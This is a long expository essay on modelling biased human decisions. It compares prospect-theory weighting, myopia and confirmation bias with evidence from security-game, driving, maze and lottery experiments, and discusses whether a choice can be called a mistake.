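Under the illusion of control, people overestimate how reliably an action has its most likely result. Chan and colleagues model this by raising each transition probability to a power n and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. For a single step with two outcomes, this is an ordinary probability weight, w(p) = pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ). With three outcomes, the weight can't be written as a function of p alone. At n = 2, a 50 per cent chance has a weight of 0.5 with one alternative, but 0.67 with two alternatives at 25 per cent each. In Shah and colleagues' navigation task, a similarly overconfident planner takes the shortest path past an area of penalties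 and underestimates the risk of slipping into it.

Someone who plans over a short horizon ignores rewards beyond it. Suppose a prize of 10 is three steps to the left and a prize of 1 is one step to the right, the walk ends at either prize, and there is no discounting. Someone who looks two steps ahead goes right. If they had started one step further left, both prizes would be two steps away, and they would go left. A distorted reward would have to make the prize of 10 feel smaller than the prize of 1 to explain the first choice, but larger to explain the second.

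The catalogue's "extremal" person cares about the best moment of an experience and ignores how long it lasts, so they prefer a single 5 to any number of 4s. Without discounting, no f can match this for sequences of every length if f(4) is positive, because enough 4s will add up to more than f(5). As with sunk costs, the modeller can add a memory to the state, in this case the highest reward so far.

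### Confirmation bias

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, model a person who must decide between two hypotheses that initially seem equally likely, using a series of signals. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis the person currently favours, they sometimes misread it as support. They are unaware of these mistakes and otherwise update their beliefs correctly.

Suppose 60 per cent of signals point to the truth, and a person misreads a quarter of the signals that contradict their belief. If they currently believe the false hypothesis, 40 per cent of signals really support it and they misread another 15 per cent as supporting it, so 55 per cent appear to confirm the mistake. Rabin and Schrag prove that if the bias is strong enough or the signals are weak enough, a person can become almost certain of the false hypothesis despite an infinite amount of evidence.

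Two thieves with confirmation bias may see the same patrol car on the same street and interpret it differently. The one who already thinks the street is safe dismisses the car as a coincidence, while the one who thinks it is guarded takes the car as confirmation. Wu and colleagues' formula gives both thieves the same perceived reward for going back, because f and w do not depend on beliefs. Adding beliefs to the state would distinguish the two thieves, but the bias would then lie in how those beliefs change, which makes it a distortion of transition probabilities.

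In the simulations in *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*, attackers with confirmation bias update their beliefs more slowly, so each deception technique works for longer. The defender gained more against them than against unbiased attackers, and gained the most against attackers who give too little weight to what was likely before the new evidence (base-rate neglect).

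One kind of confirmation bias comes to resemble a distorted probability. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* describes people who learn more from outcomes that favour the option they have just chosen. Suppose someone's estimate of an option's value moves 30 per cent of the way towards a better-than-expected outcome but only 10 per cent towards a worse one. If the option pays 10 or nothing with equal probability, the estimate averages 7.5 in the long run, as if the chance of winning were 0.75 instead of 0.5. Early on, though, the estimate depends heavily on which outcomes came first.

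Distorted perception and distorted learning can also have different long-run effects. According to *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, if misleading cues only alter how painful something feels, people's expectations still move towards the truth, though more slowly. If people also learn less from outcomes that contradict the cue, their expectations may never become accurate.

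### Why the distortion must be fixed in advance

A modeller could keep the reward form by allowing a new reward function for each case, but the model could then fit any policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a one-line proof that any policy can be made optimal by giving 0 to every action it takes and −1 to every other action. If the policy chooses a single action in each state, it is the only optimal policy under that reward. A reward of this kind would make partying every weekend, even while sick, Sam's best plan, and a different one would do the same for the opposite behaviour.

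The limits on what an unrestricted reward can express concern several policies at once. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that no Markov reward captures certain sets of acceptable behaviours or certain rankings of behaviours. For example, Skalse and Abate show that no reward expresses "always go in the same direction", because if always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is alternating between them. In a two-state example in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, reward functions can produce only half of the strict rankings of the four deterministic policies. These limits rarely help a modeller who observes one person's behaviour, because it reveals a single policy and not a ranking of all policies.

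The model's predictions therefore come from the restrictions on f and w. If f is an increasing function of the reward alone, a greedy myopic person always takes the larger of two sure rewards. Fixing the exponents at 0.88 and 0.6, as Wu and colleagues do, also lets the model predict the choice between actions a and b in advance.

Present bias can be tested in the same way if b is constant across tasks. Sending Akerlof's parcel takes 20 points of effort, and each day of delay carries a penalty of 5 points. Someone who puts it off must have b above 1.25, so they will also put off a task that takes 40 points of effort and has a penalty of less than 10 points per day. If they reliably do that task at once, a constant b cannot explain both choices.

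## What experiments with people show

Wu and colleagues did not test their model on people. They ran it on a map of 35 street intersections in San Francisco and used local crime counts to help set the rewards, but the thief was simulated and followed the model's own formulas. This simulation can show that the optimisation works, but not that real people choose as the simulated thief does. Evidence for the model has to come from experiments by other researchers, who were mostly studying other questions.

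### A treasure hunt on the metro

In the closest experiment, *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (2015), Abbasi, Short and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Players collected stars from six metro stations while avoiding two patrolling officers. The researchers were studying opportunistic theft, but they presented the game as a treasure hunt so that nobody had to act out a crime.

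Each station held between 2 and 10 stars. A player who found an officer there got no stars but was not penalised. Players could see the average share of time that officers spent at each station, but not where the officers were at that moment. Travel used up limited game time, and the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every visit. Players earned a dollar for taking part and a cent per star. The analysis covers 167 people, who each played four games.

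Abbasi and colleagues fitted their models to 70 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. Some models calculate a station's expected reward, as Wu and colleagues do. Others, called subjective-utility models, add up features of the station without multiplying stars by probabilities. Each feature, such as the station's stars, how often officers are there or how far away it is, has a fitted weight. The error in the table is the typical gap between the predicted and actual share of players making a move. AIC measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better.

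| How the model values a station | Choice rule | AIC | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Greedy | – | 0.196 |
| Expected reward | Softmax | 8801 | 0.187 |
| Expected reward | Proportional, with a fitted power | 8748 | 0.180 |
| Expected reward with weighted probabilities | Proportional, with a fitted power | 8623 | 0.178 |
| Sum of features | Softmax | 8461 | 0.175 |
| Sum of features, with other weights when an officer is in sight | Softmax | 8443 | 0.170 |
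| The same, with weighted probabilities | Softmax | 8364 | 0.164 |
| The same, with stars relative to the current station | Softmax | 8362 | 0.164 |

The fourth row comes closest to the model of Wu and colleagues. Their choice rule differs mainly in fixing the power at 1, while the fitted power is 1.24 (or 1.20 without probability weights). The proportional rule looked too erratic for choices between pairs of gambles, but here it is roughly right. It also fits better than softmax when both use expected reward.

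All the feature models predict better than all the expected-reward models, and the best one clearly beats softmax on expected reward (p = 0.005). Abbasi and colleagues conclude that adding prospect theory improves the predictions further, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their best model is not significantly better than the same kind of feature model without prospect theory (p = 0.43). Adding probability weights improves AIC by 79 points for two extra parameters, but the AIC calculation assumes that every move is independent evidence, although the same 167 people made all of them.

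### Opposite curves from the same players

The weighting function in this study has two parameters:

w(p) = δp^κ / (δp^κ + (1 − p)^κ).

With κ below 1, the curve has the usual prospect-theory shape. With κ above 1, it is S-shaped, so small probabilities are underweighted and large ones are overweighted. The parameter δ raises or lowers the whole curve.

Abbasi and colleagues report that their players' curve was S-shaped, "the exact opposite of prospect theory". This holds for their feature models, where κ is 1.6, but the fitted κ for their expected-reward model is 0.6, the value Wu and colleagues use. Abbasi and colleagues do not discuss this difference. The table shows how each curve changes some true probabilities. The last column comes from a poaching experiment described below.

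| True probability | Wu and colleagues | Abbasi and colleagues, expected reward | Abbasi and colleagues, features | Poaching game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Both of Abbasi and colleagues' curves overweight the chance of meeting an officer in the middle of the range. The curves differ mainly at small chances, where the prospect-theory pattern matters most for predicting how people respond to long shots and rare disasters.

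Part of the disagreement may come from the models rather than the players. A feature model with softmax will make someone seem to underrate small chances even if they perceive probabilities perfectly and choose in proportion to expected reward. For this person, raising the chance of an officer at a station from 0 to 10 per cent cuts the station's expected reward by a tenth, and also the odds of choosing it over any other station. Raising the chance from 80 to 90 per cent halves the odds. In the model, equal steps in the weighted probability always cut the odds by the same factor, so the fitted curve has to be shallow at the bottom and steep at the top. This would explain the lower half of an S, but not why the curve flattens again higher up.

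### Poachers over five rounds

In *A Game of Thrones*, also published in 2015, Kar, Fang and colleagues had people play as poachers in a park divided into 25 cells, with rangers in 9 of them at any time. Players placed one snare per round, using a map that showed the reward, the penalty and the chance of a ranger for every cell. A separate group played against each patrol-planning method on each map, completing five rounds over about two weeks. An average of 38 people per group finished all five.

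Kar and colleagues first used a feature model with true probabilities. The chance of a ranger had a positive weight, as if players were attracted to guards, although they mostly avoided heavily guarded cells. When the model included probability weighting, the feature's weight became negative, as expected, and the fitted probability-weighting curve was S-shaped. One fit to first-round data gave κ = 1.6 and δ = 1.2, the values used for the last column of the table.

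I suspect that the strange result also has another cause. In the same fits, the reward had a negative weight, as if players disliked catching hippos. The rangers' first-round strategy aimed to limit the worst possible loss, which means putting more rangers where there are more animals. Rewards and the number of rangers therefore rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. This difficulty might partly affect the shape of a flexible curve, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the S-shape also appeared in later rounds, when the rangers followed other strategies, and with all four layouts of animals.

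A follow-up, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), tested whether the curve's shape depended on the formula by replacing the sum of features with a prospect-theory utility, which multiplies outcomes by weighted probabilities. The curve was still S-shaped, so adding up features cannot be the only reason for the shape in this game. The prospect-theory utility also predicted choices less well than the sum of features, which counts against the multiplication in Wu and colleagues' formula.

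*When AI helps Wildlife Conservation* (2017), a thesis on the same experiments, tried Prelec's weighting function. The function's exponent is normally restricted to values below 1, which allow only the prospect-theory shape. Under this restriction, a fit cannot produce an S-shape, regardless of how people behave. When the thesis allowed values above 1, the fitted curve was again S-shaped.

### What the opposite curve would change

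If people's probability weights are S-shaped, the mistake in Wu and colleagues' two-action example disappears. With the curve from the poaching game and the usual outcome exponent of 0.88, the 10 per cent chance of getting 5 gets very little weight. The person values action a at 1.94 and action b at 2.44, and so correctly takes b. Cumulative weights lead to the same choice, with values of 1.92 and 2.24.

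A person with S-shaped weights makes different mistakes from one who follows Wu and colleagues' formula. A 5 per cent chance of winning 100 is worth 5 on average. Under the formula it feels as good as a sure 10, so the person buys too many lottery tickets. Under the S-shaped poaching curve it feels as good as a sure 0.6, so the person turns down unlikely bets that are worth taking.

The curve also determines how people respond to guards. Raising the chance of meeting a guard from 0 to 5 per cent adds 0.13 to the weight given to that chance under Wu and colleagues' formula, but only 0.01 under the poaching curve. Raising it from 40 to 50 per cent adds 0.05 under the formula and 0.16 under the poaching curve. Thin patrols would therefore worry a thief with prospect-theory weights much more than one with S-shaped weights, who would barely notice them.

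These curves do not transfer directly to the San Francisco simulation. In the games, people weight the chance that someone is guarding the target. In the simulation, patrols reduce the reward at an intersection, and w applies to the chance that the thief ends up at the intended intersection, which is at least 95 per cent. If the thief has a 5 per cent chance of ending up at one particular other intersection, it gets 15 per cent of the total weight under Wu and colleagues' formula and 1 per cent under the poaching curve.

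### Separating distortion from noise

A model with a distorted reward can predict people's choices well just because its choice rule allows for random error. To measure what the distortion adds, a study has to compare the model with one that has the same choice rule but an undistorted reward.

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, tested whether greedy models predict people's choices better with prospect theory's distorted rewards or with true expected rewards. Players chose one of eight gates, three of which had guards, after seeing each gate's reward, penalty and chance of a guard. At least 80 people played each version of the game, and they got no feedback until the end, so they could not learn from their results. On games that had not been used for fitting, a greedy model with prospect theory's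 standard parameters predicted the chosen gate 29 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a greedy model with true expected rewards and 12.5 per cent for random guessing. Fitting the prospect-theory parameters to earlier players did not improve the model's predictions.

Softmax on true expected rewards predicted shares of choices that were about 0.22 from the actual shares, compared with 0.76 for the greedy model with true rewards and 0.81 for the greedy model with prospect theory. The greedy models therefore mostly missed the spread of people's choices, which a distortion alone cannot produce. Yang and colleagues did not combine prospect theory with softmax. In the treasure hunt, where the proportional rule was the same with and without probability weights, the weights reduced the typical error only from 0.180 to 0.178.

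Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, compared two models that apply softmax, one to expected rewards and the other to values from cumulative prospect theory. They wanted robots to predict what people working or driving near them would do.

In their driving study, 30 people decided whether to stop at a yellow light or accelerate. Running a red light meant a 500-dollar ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning a rental car late. When the light turned red 95 per cent of the time, stopping was the better choice and the two models predicted people's choices equally well. When it turned red only 5 per cent of the time, accelerating was better on average, but most people still stopped, and the prospect-theory model predicted their choices far more accurately. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' exponents, which imply that a 5 per cent chance of losing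 500 dollars feels as bad as a sure loss of about 51 dollars, roughly twice the average loss of 25 dollars.

In another study, people and a robot stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 if it stood but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower, and the ten participants in a laboratory study chose it in 75 per cent of trials. Kwon and colleagues' prospect-theory model matched the online choices far better than a softmax model based on expected reward.

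This result is weaker support for prospect theory than it seems. Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to the same choices they used to score them. With two options and several free parameters, a prospect-theory model can match almost any split. Softmax on expected reward can never give the option with the lower expected reward more than half of the choices, so it was bound to fit worse once most people picked the stable tower.

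With the standard exponents of 0.88 and 0.6, the stable tower has a perceived value of 14.0 and the unstable one 15.7. These parameters wrongly predict that people will gamble on the unstable tower, when most people chose the stable one. The poaching curve gives the unstable tower a value of only 6.9 and predicts the majority choice correctly. One possible reason is that online participants were not told the 20 per cent chance of success and had to infer it from five videos, one of which showed the unstable tower standing.

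Kwon and colleagues' best test is a small maze experiment in the appendix, in which 17 people each played two games. Players could see the rewards in two versions of a maze, but did not know which version they were in. The chance was 95 per cent for one and 5 per cent for the other. The researchers fitted each model to one game and tested it on the other, and the prospect-theory model predicted the held-out choices better (p < 0.05).

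Two choices in the mazes help to distinguish the curves. Twelve of the 17 players went for a 5 per cent chance of 25 instead of a sure 2, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 on average. Fifteen gave up a reward of 1.6 that carried a 5 per cent risk of losing 10, and took about 0.9 instead, although the risky route was worth more on average. Wu and colleagues' exponents predict both majorities, even without loss aversion, and the poaching curve predicts neither. (If players had tossed coins, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about 14 per cent of the time, so the second choice is much stronger evidence.)

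The mazes and the poaching game thus support opposite curves for small probabilities. This may be partly because Kwon and colleagues deliberately attached very large rewards and penalties to the unlikely maze, which may have drawn attention to it. In the poaching and treasure games, the unlikely event was usually just running into a guard. The tasks also differ in many other ways.

### Felt amounts

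The security games provide little evidence that people distort the size of rewards. In the treasure hunt, the best outcome exponent for the number of stars was 1, which means no distortion. Yang and colleagues also estimated an exponent of 1 for gains, but 0.6 for losses, and losses weighed 2.2 times as much as gains.

These games are not very sensitive tests of the outcome distortion. With an exponent of 0.88, a station with 10 stars feels 4.1 times as good as one with 2 stars, instead of 5 times. The players chose so erratically that a difference this small could easily go undetected.

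Abbasi and colleagues also tried measuring stars from a reference point, the number at the player's current station. Moving from a station with 10 stars to one with 2 then counts as a loss of 8. In this version, gains mattered more than losses, the opposite of loss aversion. A gain of 4 stars had a felt value of 3.0, and a loss of 4 had a felt value of −2.1. But nobody lost any stars by moving, so this is weak evidence of how people feel about real losses. The version with a reference point predicted no better than the one without (p = 0.99).

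The strongest evidence for distorted amounts comes from a much larger experiment, reported in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (Hong, Fan and Wang, 2026). In it, 2,640 people acted as a supplier with two potential customers. Each customer had some chance of buying, and a promotion could raise that chance for one of them. The payoff depended on how many sales the supplier made. Half of the participants saw only each customer's chance of buying, and the other half also saw the resulting probabilities of zero, one and two sales.

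The table gives the mean squared error of four models on problems the researchers did not use to fit them. All four use softmax.

| Model | Sales probabilities hidden | Sales probabilities shown |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.0713 | 0.0405 |
| Distorted outcomes only | 0.0426 | 0.0316 |
| Distorted outcomes, separate probability weights | 0.0401 | 0.0316 |
| Distorted outcomes, cumulative weights | 0.0412 | 0.0315 |

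The outcome distortion improves the predictions a lot in both groups. Hong and colleagues do not give its exponent, but they report weights for a mathematically equivalent model that fits almost exactly as well. These weights imply that two sales felt about 1.4 times as good as one. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5, which is a much stronger distortion than an exponent of 0.88 produces.

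### When people cannot see the odds

Once Hong and colleagues' model includes distorted outcomes, probability weights add practically nothing for people who saw the sales probabilities and help slightly for people who did not. One would expect the opposite if the weights described how people perceive stated probabilities. Working out the sales probabilities by hand takes several multiplications for each option, and Hong and colleagues consider it implausible that participants did this.

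Hong and colleagues therefore used a computer search to find simpler formulas. For the group that did not see the sales probabilities, one formula had an error of 0.0323, lower than that of every model in the table. It uses each customer's chance of buying after the promotion, the size of the increase and one customer's initial chance, and does not require calculating the distribution of sales. For the other group, they could explain the change in behaviour by adding a prospect-theory valuation to such a formula. They interpret this to mean that people mainly respond to salient features and start to value the whole gamble only when someone presents it to them.

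This fits the success of feature models in the security games. It is also a problem for applying the perceived immediate reward to a thief on a street, who never sees a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The formula may still predict the thief's choices reasonably well, since prospect theory did well even in the group with hidden probabilities. But its parameters would then summarise a rule of thumb and could change with the situation.

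Hong and colleagues also provide some evidence about the choice rule. Each participant faced the same problems with payoffs of 30 and of 100 per sale. If people distort outcomes with a power function, raising all payoffs by the same factor should make a softmax chooser more consistent but should not affect a proportional chooser. In the group with hidden probabilities, people responded slightly more strongly to differences between the customers when the payoff was higher, with correlations of about 0.18. Hong and colleagues did not find this pattern in the other group.

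### Memory and planning

Wu and colleagues assume that people have no memory, but results from the poaching game cast doubt on this. After a successful attack, 75 per cent of players attacked a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52 per cent after a failed one. Some of this gap could arise without memory, because attacks succeed more often in lightly guarded cells, which may remain attractive in the next round. However, Kar and colleagues also planned patrols with a model that included players' past successes and failures. These patrols protected the animals better than patrols based on a similar model without this history, which suggests that players learned from earlier rounds.

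The assumption of myopia remains largely untested. All of Abbasi and colleagues' models include only the next station, while both models in Kwon and colleagues' maze study calculate the value of future rewards. Neither study compares a myopic person with a planner who has the same distortion, so neither shows how far ahead people looked.

The best-supported part of the model is its noisy choice rule, under which people choose options that look better more often, but not always. There is also good evidence that expected value alone does not explain people's choices. The exponents, 0.88 for outcomes and 0.6 for probabilities, have much less support, since Wu and colleagues took them from research on one-off gambles with stated probabilities. In the treasure hunt, where people moved from place to place, the feature model with absolute star counts gave exponents of 1 for outcomes and 1.6 for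 probabilities.

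## Telling a distorted reward from a different goal or a different world

Experiments can show how people choose, but not whether they choose badly. To call a choice a mistake, a modeller needs three premises:

1. The true reward is the right standard for the person's choices.
2. The person chooses by comparing perceived immediate rewards.
3. The perceived and true rewards differ enough to change which action looks best.

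If all three hold, the person sometimes takes an action that is worse by the right standard. But someone who rejects one of the premises can often explain the same behaviour. In the two-action example, action a gives 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 2, and action b gives 2.5 for certain. Suppose a greedy person takes a:

| Explanation | Value of a | Value of b | Is it a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
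| Distorted reward, as in Wu and colleagues | 2.07 | 1.86 | Yes, it costs 0.2 |
| Different goal: an outcome is worth its cube to this person | 19.7 | 15.6 | No |
| Different world: the chance of getting 5 is really 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 | No |

One choice cannot settle which explanation is right, and some kinds of further data cannot settle it either.

### Whose standard?

The true reward in Wu and colleagues' model is the defender's valuation, which may differ from the thief's. A thief may prefer a street corner for reasons the defender doesn't know, such as a friend who lives nearby. This difference hardly matters to the defender, who only has to predict where the thief will go, but it matters to anyone who wants to help the person being modelled or to say that the person has lost something.

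Economists disagree about whether people have true preferences distinct from their choices. Some use "preference" for whatever a person chooses, so by this definition nobody can choose against their preferences. Others, including Oprea (2024) in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, use it only for the ranking that matters for the person's welfare, so a choice can fail to match it.

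Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, take the second view but doubt that evidence could ever prove a person's objective wrong. They call a choice improvable if a planner with the person's information and goals, and a perfect ability to optimise, would choose differently. Someone may drink too many sugary drinks because of false beliefs about the health risks, which a researcher can document. But if the person knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further fact shows that they are wrong.

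Choice data can rule out simple goals. For example, cubing the outcomes cannot explain the majority choices in both of Kahneman and Tversky's questions about 3,000 and 4,000 pounds. But a more complicated goal can explain them. Someone might care about certainty itself, perhaps because they would bitterly regret gambling away a sure 3,000 pounds.

The outcome distortion f is even harder to classify. A person who misperceives a reward of 100 as 57.5 and a person who really gets 57.5 units of satisfaction from it make the same choices in every gamble. The modeller can call f a bias only by assuming that satisfaction should rise in proportion to the reward.

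### Lotteries without risk

One reply is to test people on tasks where nearly every goal leads to the same answer. Oprea described 100 boxes to participants, for example 90 containing 25 dollars and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, a participant received the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all the boxes, 22.50 dollars in this example. Participants stated the sure sum that each version was worth to them. Valuing the mirror version at anything other than 22.50 dollars is a mistake for anyone who wants more money, whatever their attitude to risk.

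The 184 participants in the main experiment showed the usual prospect-theory pattern in the lotteries. They overvalued small chances of a gain, undervalued large ones, and did the reverse for losses. In the mirrors, this pattern was 97 per cent as strong, and apparent loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong. People who deviated more in one version also tended to deviate more in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14 per cent showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

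Oprea concludes that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of combining many amounts into one value, not from people's attitudes to risk. This would support the first premise, since people make the same errors where the average is clearly the right answer. It would also mean that w no longer describes how people perceive chance. Oprea also found that changing how people stated their valuations had about four times as much effect as removing the risk, which fits this reading.

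The finding is in dispute. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) grants that the pattern in mirrors seems to disappear if one drops the 75 per cent of participants who made any error in the training questions and looks at the median of the rest, but answers that the pattern remains in their mean. Both can be true if some people who passed the training questions err a lot while the typical one does not. On the blog Data Colada, one of the critics also objects that the original paper does not explain how complexity would lead to the particular errors that prospect theory predicts.

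Bernheim and colleagues ran a similar comparison as part of a series of experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants chose between a sure sum and a chance of winning 30 dollars, with the sure sum one dollar above or below the gamble's average value. Someone who cared only about the average would take the sure sum half the time, but participants took it 74 per cent of the time. Misunderstanding does not seem to be the reason, because participants who correctly wrote down the chances and payments before choosing took the sure sum more often than those who got them wrong (75 against 67 per cent).

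In the riskless version of the tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but participants had to work out that amount from a formula. Some people mistook these tasks for gambles. Among people who were not confused, the preference for the "safe" option was much weaker in the riskless tasks but stayed strong in the real gambles. This suggests that at least some risk aversion is a preference, or an error that arises only when there is risk. The experiments did not test loss aversion, so that part of Oprea's result remains open.

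Bernheim and colleagues also tried using people's own doubts to detect mistakes. Treating low confidence as the sign of a mistake implied that people err by failing to be risk averse, whereas treating the same errors in riskless tasks as the sign implied that risk aversion is the mistake. They found that low confidence was often unrelated to poor decisions. Some people were unsure only because the gamble might turn out badly.

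The safest tests of the first premise are therefore choices where the person understands both options and one is better for every plausible goal. The choice between a and b is not such a test, because only a offers a chance of 5.

### A careful planner near ruin

The second premise is that people follow perceived immediate rewards. But someone could see every reward and probability correctly, plan ahead, and still look loss averse. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, shows how this can happen when a bad enough run of losses ends the decision process, as bankruptcy does.

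In Chen's main example, the state is the person's distance from catastrophe. The safe action always adds 1. The risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and subtracts 30 with probability 0.35, so it adds 5.1 on average. Reaching zero brings a further penalty of 100 and ends the process. The discount factor γ is 0.95, and each reward equals the change in the state, with no distortion.

A myopic person with true perception would always gamble, because the immediate reward is 5.1 for gambling and 1 for playing safe. The optimal planner plays safe in the 30 states nearest to catastrophe, where a single loss would lead to catastrophe. At a distance of 30, solving the Bellman equation gives a value of about 59 for playing safe and about 18 for gambling. One safe step takes the planner to a distance of 31, where they can survive a loss and start to gamble.

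If both actions lose on average, the planner behaves in the opposite way. In another of Chen's examples, the safe action subtracts 16. The risky action adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, so it loses 18 on average. Within 16 steps of catastrophe, the safe action makes catastrophe certain, while the risky one has a 40 per cent chance of delaying it, so the planner gambles there and plays safe further away. Together, the two examples resemble prospect theory's prediction that people avoid risk for gains and seek it for losses.

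Chen solved 495 versions of the problem with different payoffs, probabilities and discount factors. Near catastrophe, the optimal policy was to play safe when both actions gained on average and to gamble when both lost on average. A simple learning program that was not given the probabilities also learned this behaviour by trial and error, so a person would not need to calculate the optimal policy to behave this way.

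Chen also measures how much more a loss reduces the planner's future value than a win increases it. In the first example, this ratio settles at about 2.23 far from catastrophe. The reason is easiest to see from the value that the planner would have if catastrophe were impossible, which is 5.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 102 in every state. The risk of catastrophe makes the actual value fall short of 102. Far from catastrophe, a win multiplies this shortfall by z and a loss multiplies it by z^(−r), where r = 30/24 = 1.25 is the size of a loss relative to a win. The Bellman equation then requires

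γ [p z + (1 − p) z^(−r)] = 1,

where p = 0.65 is the chance of winning. The solution below 1 is z = 0.60, and z^(−r) is 1.89. Starting from a shortfall of 1, a win removes 0.40 and a loss adds 0.89, and 0.89 / 0.40 is about 2.23.

This is close to the figure of 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for loss aversion, but the match depends on the numbers chosen. If wins and losses are equally large, the ratio is 1.55 for a 55 per cent chance of winning and 4.34 for an 80 per cent chance. Chen warns against treating the ratio as an estimate of psychological loss aversion. The ratio does not measure caution either, since it settles at 2.23 far from catastrophe, where the planner accepts every gamble.

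Chen does not offer this as an explanation of human behaviour, and the model leaves out probability weighting and reference points. It also cannot apply directly to most of the evidence for prospect theory, which comes from one-off gambles that could not ruin anyone. It is more relevant to a thief whose career ends with an arrest. A modeller who assumes that such a thief is myopic could mistake the thief's foresight for loss aversion.

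The two explanations predict different choices as the distance from ruin changes. Suppose a myopic person perceives gains and probabilities correctly but multiplies losses by λ. They refuse Chen's first gamble if 0.65 × 24 − λ × 0.35 × 30 is less than 1, which requires λ to be above 1.39. If λ is fixed, they make the same choice at every distance from ruin, whereas the planner refuses the gamble at a distance of 30 and accepts it at 31. The modeller can therefore test the explanations by offering the same gamble to people with small and large reserves, although people's reference points may also change with their reserves.

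### The same actions in another world

Even if people follow perceived rewards, an observer may be unable to tell whether those rewards differ from the true ones. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a person who repeatedly chooses between options, or "arms", each of which pays 1 with an unknown probability and otherwise 0. The person learns these probabilities from experience, but with a fixed perceptual bias. They perceive a 1 as a 1 with probability u, and a 0 as a 1 with probability v.

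If an arm really succeeds with probability μ, the person perceives a success with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

For example, let u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, a severe bias that makes most failures look like successes and most successes look like failures:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real chance of success in the biased person's world | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the biased person perceives a success | 0.45 | 0.65 |
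| Real chance of success in the unbiased person's world | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The biased person comes to prefer arm 2, whose average reward is 0.4 lower per round. The unbiased person also comes to prefer arm 2, but in their case the preference is correct.

Biechy and colleagues assume that both people start with the same beliefs and use *Thompson sampling*. In each round, each person draws a success rate for each arm from their current beliefs and chooses the arm with the higher draw. Suppose both initially consider every success rate equally likely and try arm 1 first. A perceived success raises the chance of choosing arm 1 again to 2/3, and a perceived failure lowers it to 1/3. Either person therefore repeats arm 1 with probability 0.45 × 2/3 + 0.55 × 1/3, or about 48 per cent.

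The proof repeats this step. After the same perceived results, the two people have the same beliefs, so they choose each arm with the same probability. Whichever arm they choose, the next perceived result has the same distribution for both. Each sequence of actions, whatever its length, therefore has the same probability for both people, and no method that uses only the actions can tell them apart better than chance. In simulations, the classifiers that Biechy and colleagues trained were right about 50 per cent of the time.

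The person in Wu and colleagues' model already knows the probabilities, so this theorem does not apply, but a simpler equivalence does. In the two-action example, action a feels like 4.12 with weight 0.188 and 1.84 with weight 0.703. An unbiased person would value it the same in a world where it really gave those rewards, with the weights as their probabilities, and nothing otherwise.

Observing the world as well as the person's actions can help separate these explanations. In the example with two arms, an observer who also sees the results will soon learn which arm actually gives more reward. Biechy and colleagues' simulations confirm that an observer with this information can tell the two people apart. A defender who knows the transition probabilities and has counted what is at each corner is in a similar position. The problem is worst for someone who has only a log of actions, such as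 a record of clicks.

### When interfering helps

An observer who cannot see the results may still be able to change them. Biechy and colleagues consider an observer who makes an arm fail many times in a row. This can reveal that a person has confirmation bias. In their model, the more confident such a person is in an arm, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes.

Suppose someone's past experience of an arm is equivalent to four successes and no failures, so they estimate its success rate at 5/6. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased person lowers the estimate to 5/22, or about 23 per cent, and will probably try another arm. A person who perceived all 16 as successes raises it to 21/22, or about 95 per cent, and keeps choosing the arm.

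Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the bias is strong enough, a finite number of forced failures can separate the two people as reliably as the observer wants. In their simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate them well if the observer could also force the person to keep choosing the arm, and 27 if the person chose freely. However, the simulated bias was so extreme that, even at the start, the person would perceive fewer than one failure in 3,000 correctly. Weaker biases are harder to detect, and Biechy and colleagues accept that even 16 failures in a row would be too disruptive for real users. They also call for a strict ban on fabricating results, and say safe tests need people's consent, low stakes and verifiable counter-evidence.

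Forced failures do not expose a fixed bias when v = 0, because the person then misses some successes but perceives every failure correctly. A biased person who notices half of all successes therefore records a forced failure exactly as an unbiased person does. In the other rounds, the two still perceive successes equally often, so the observer cannot tell them apart.

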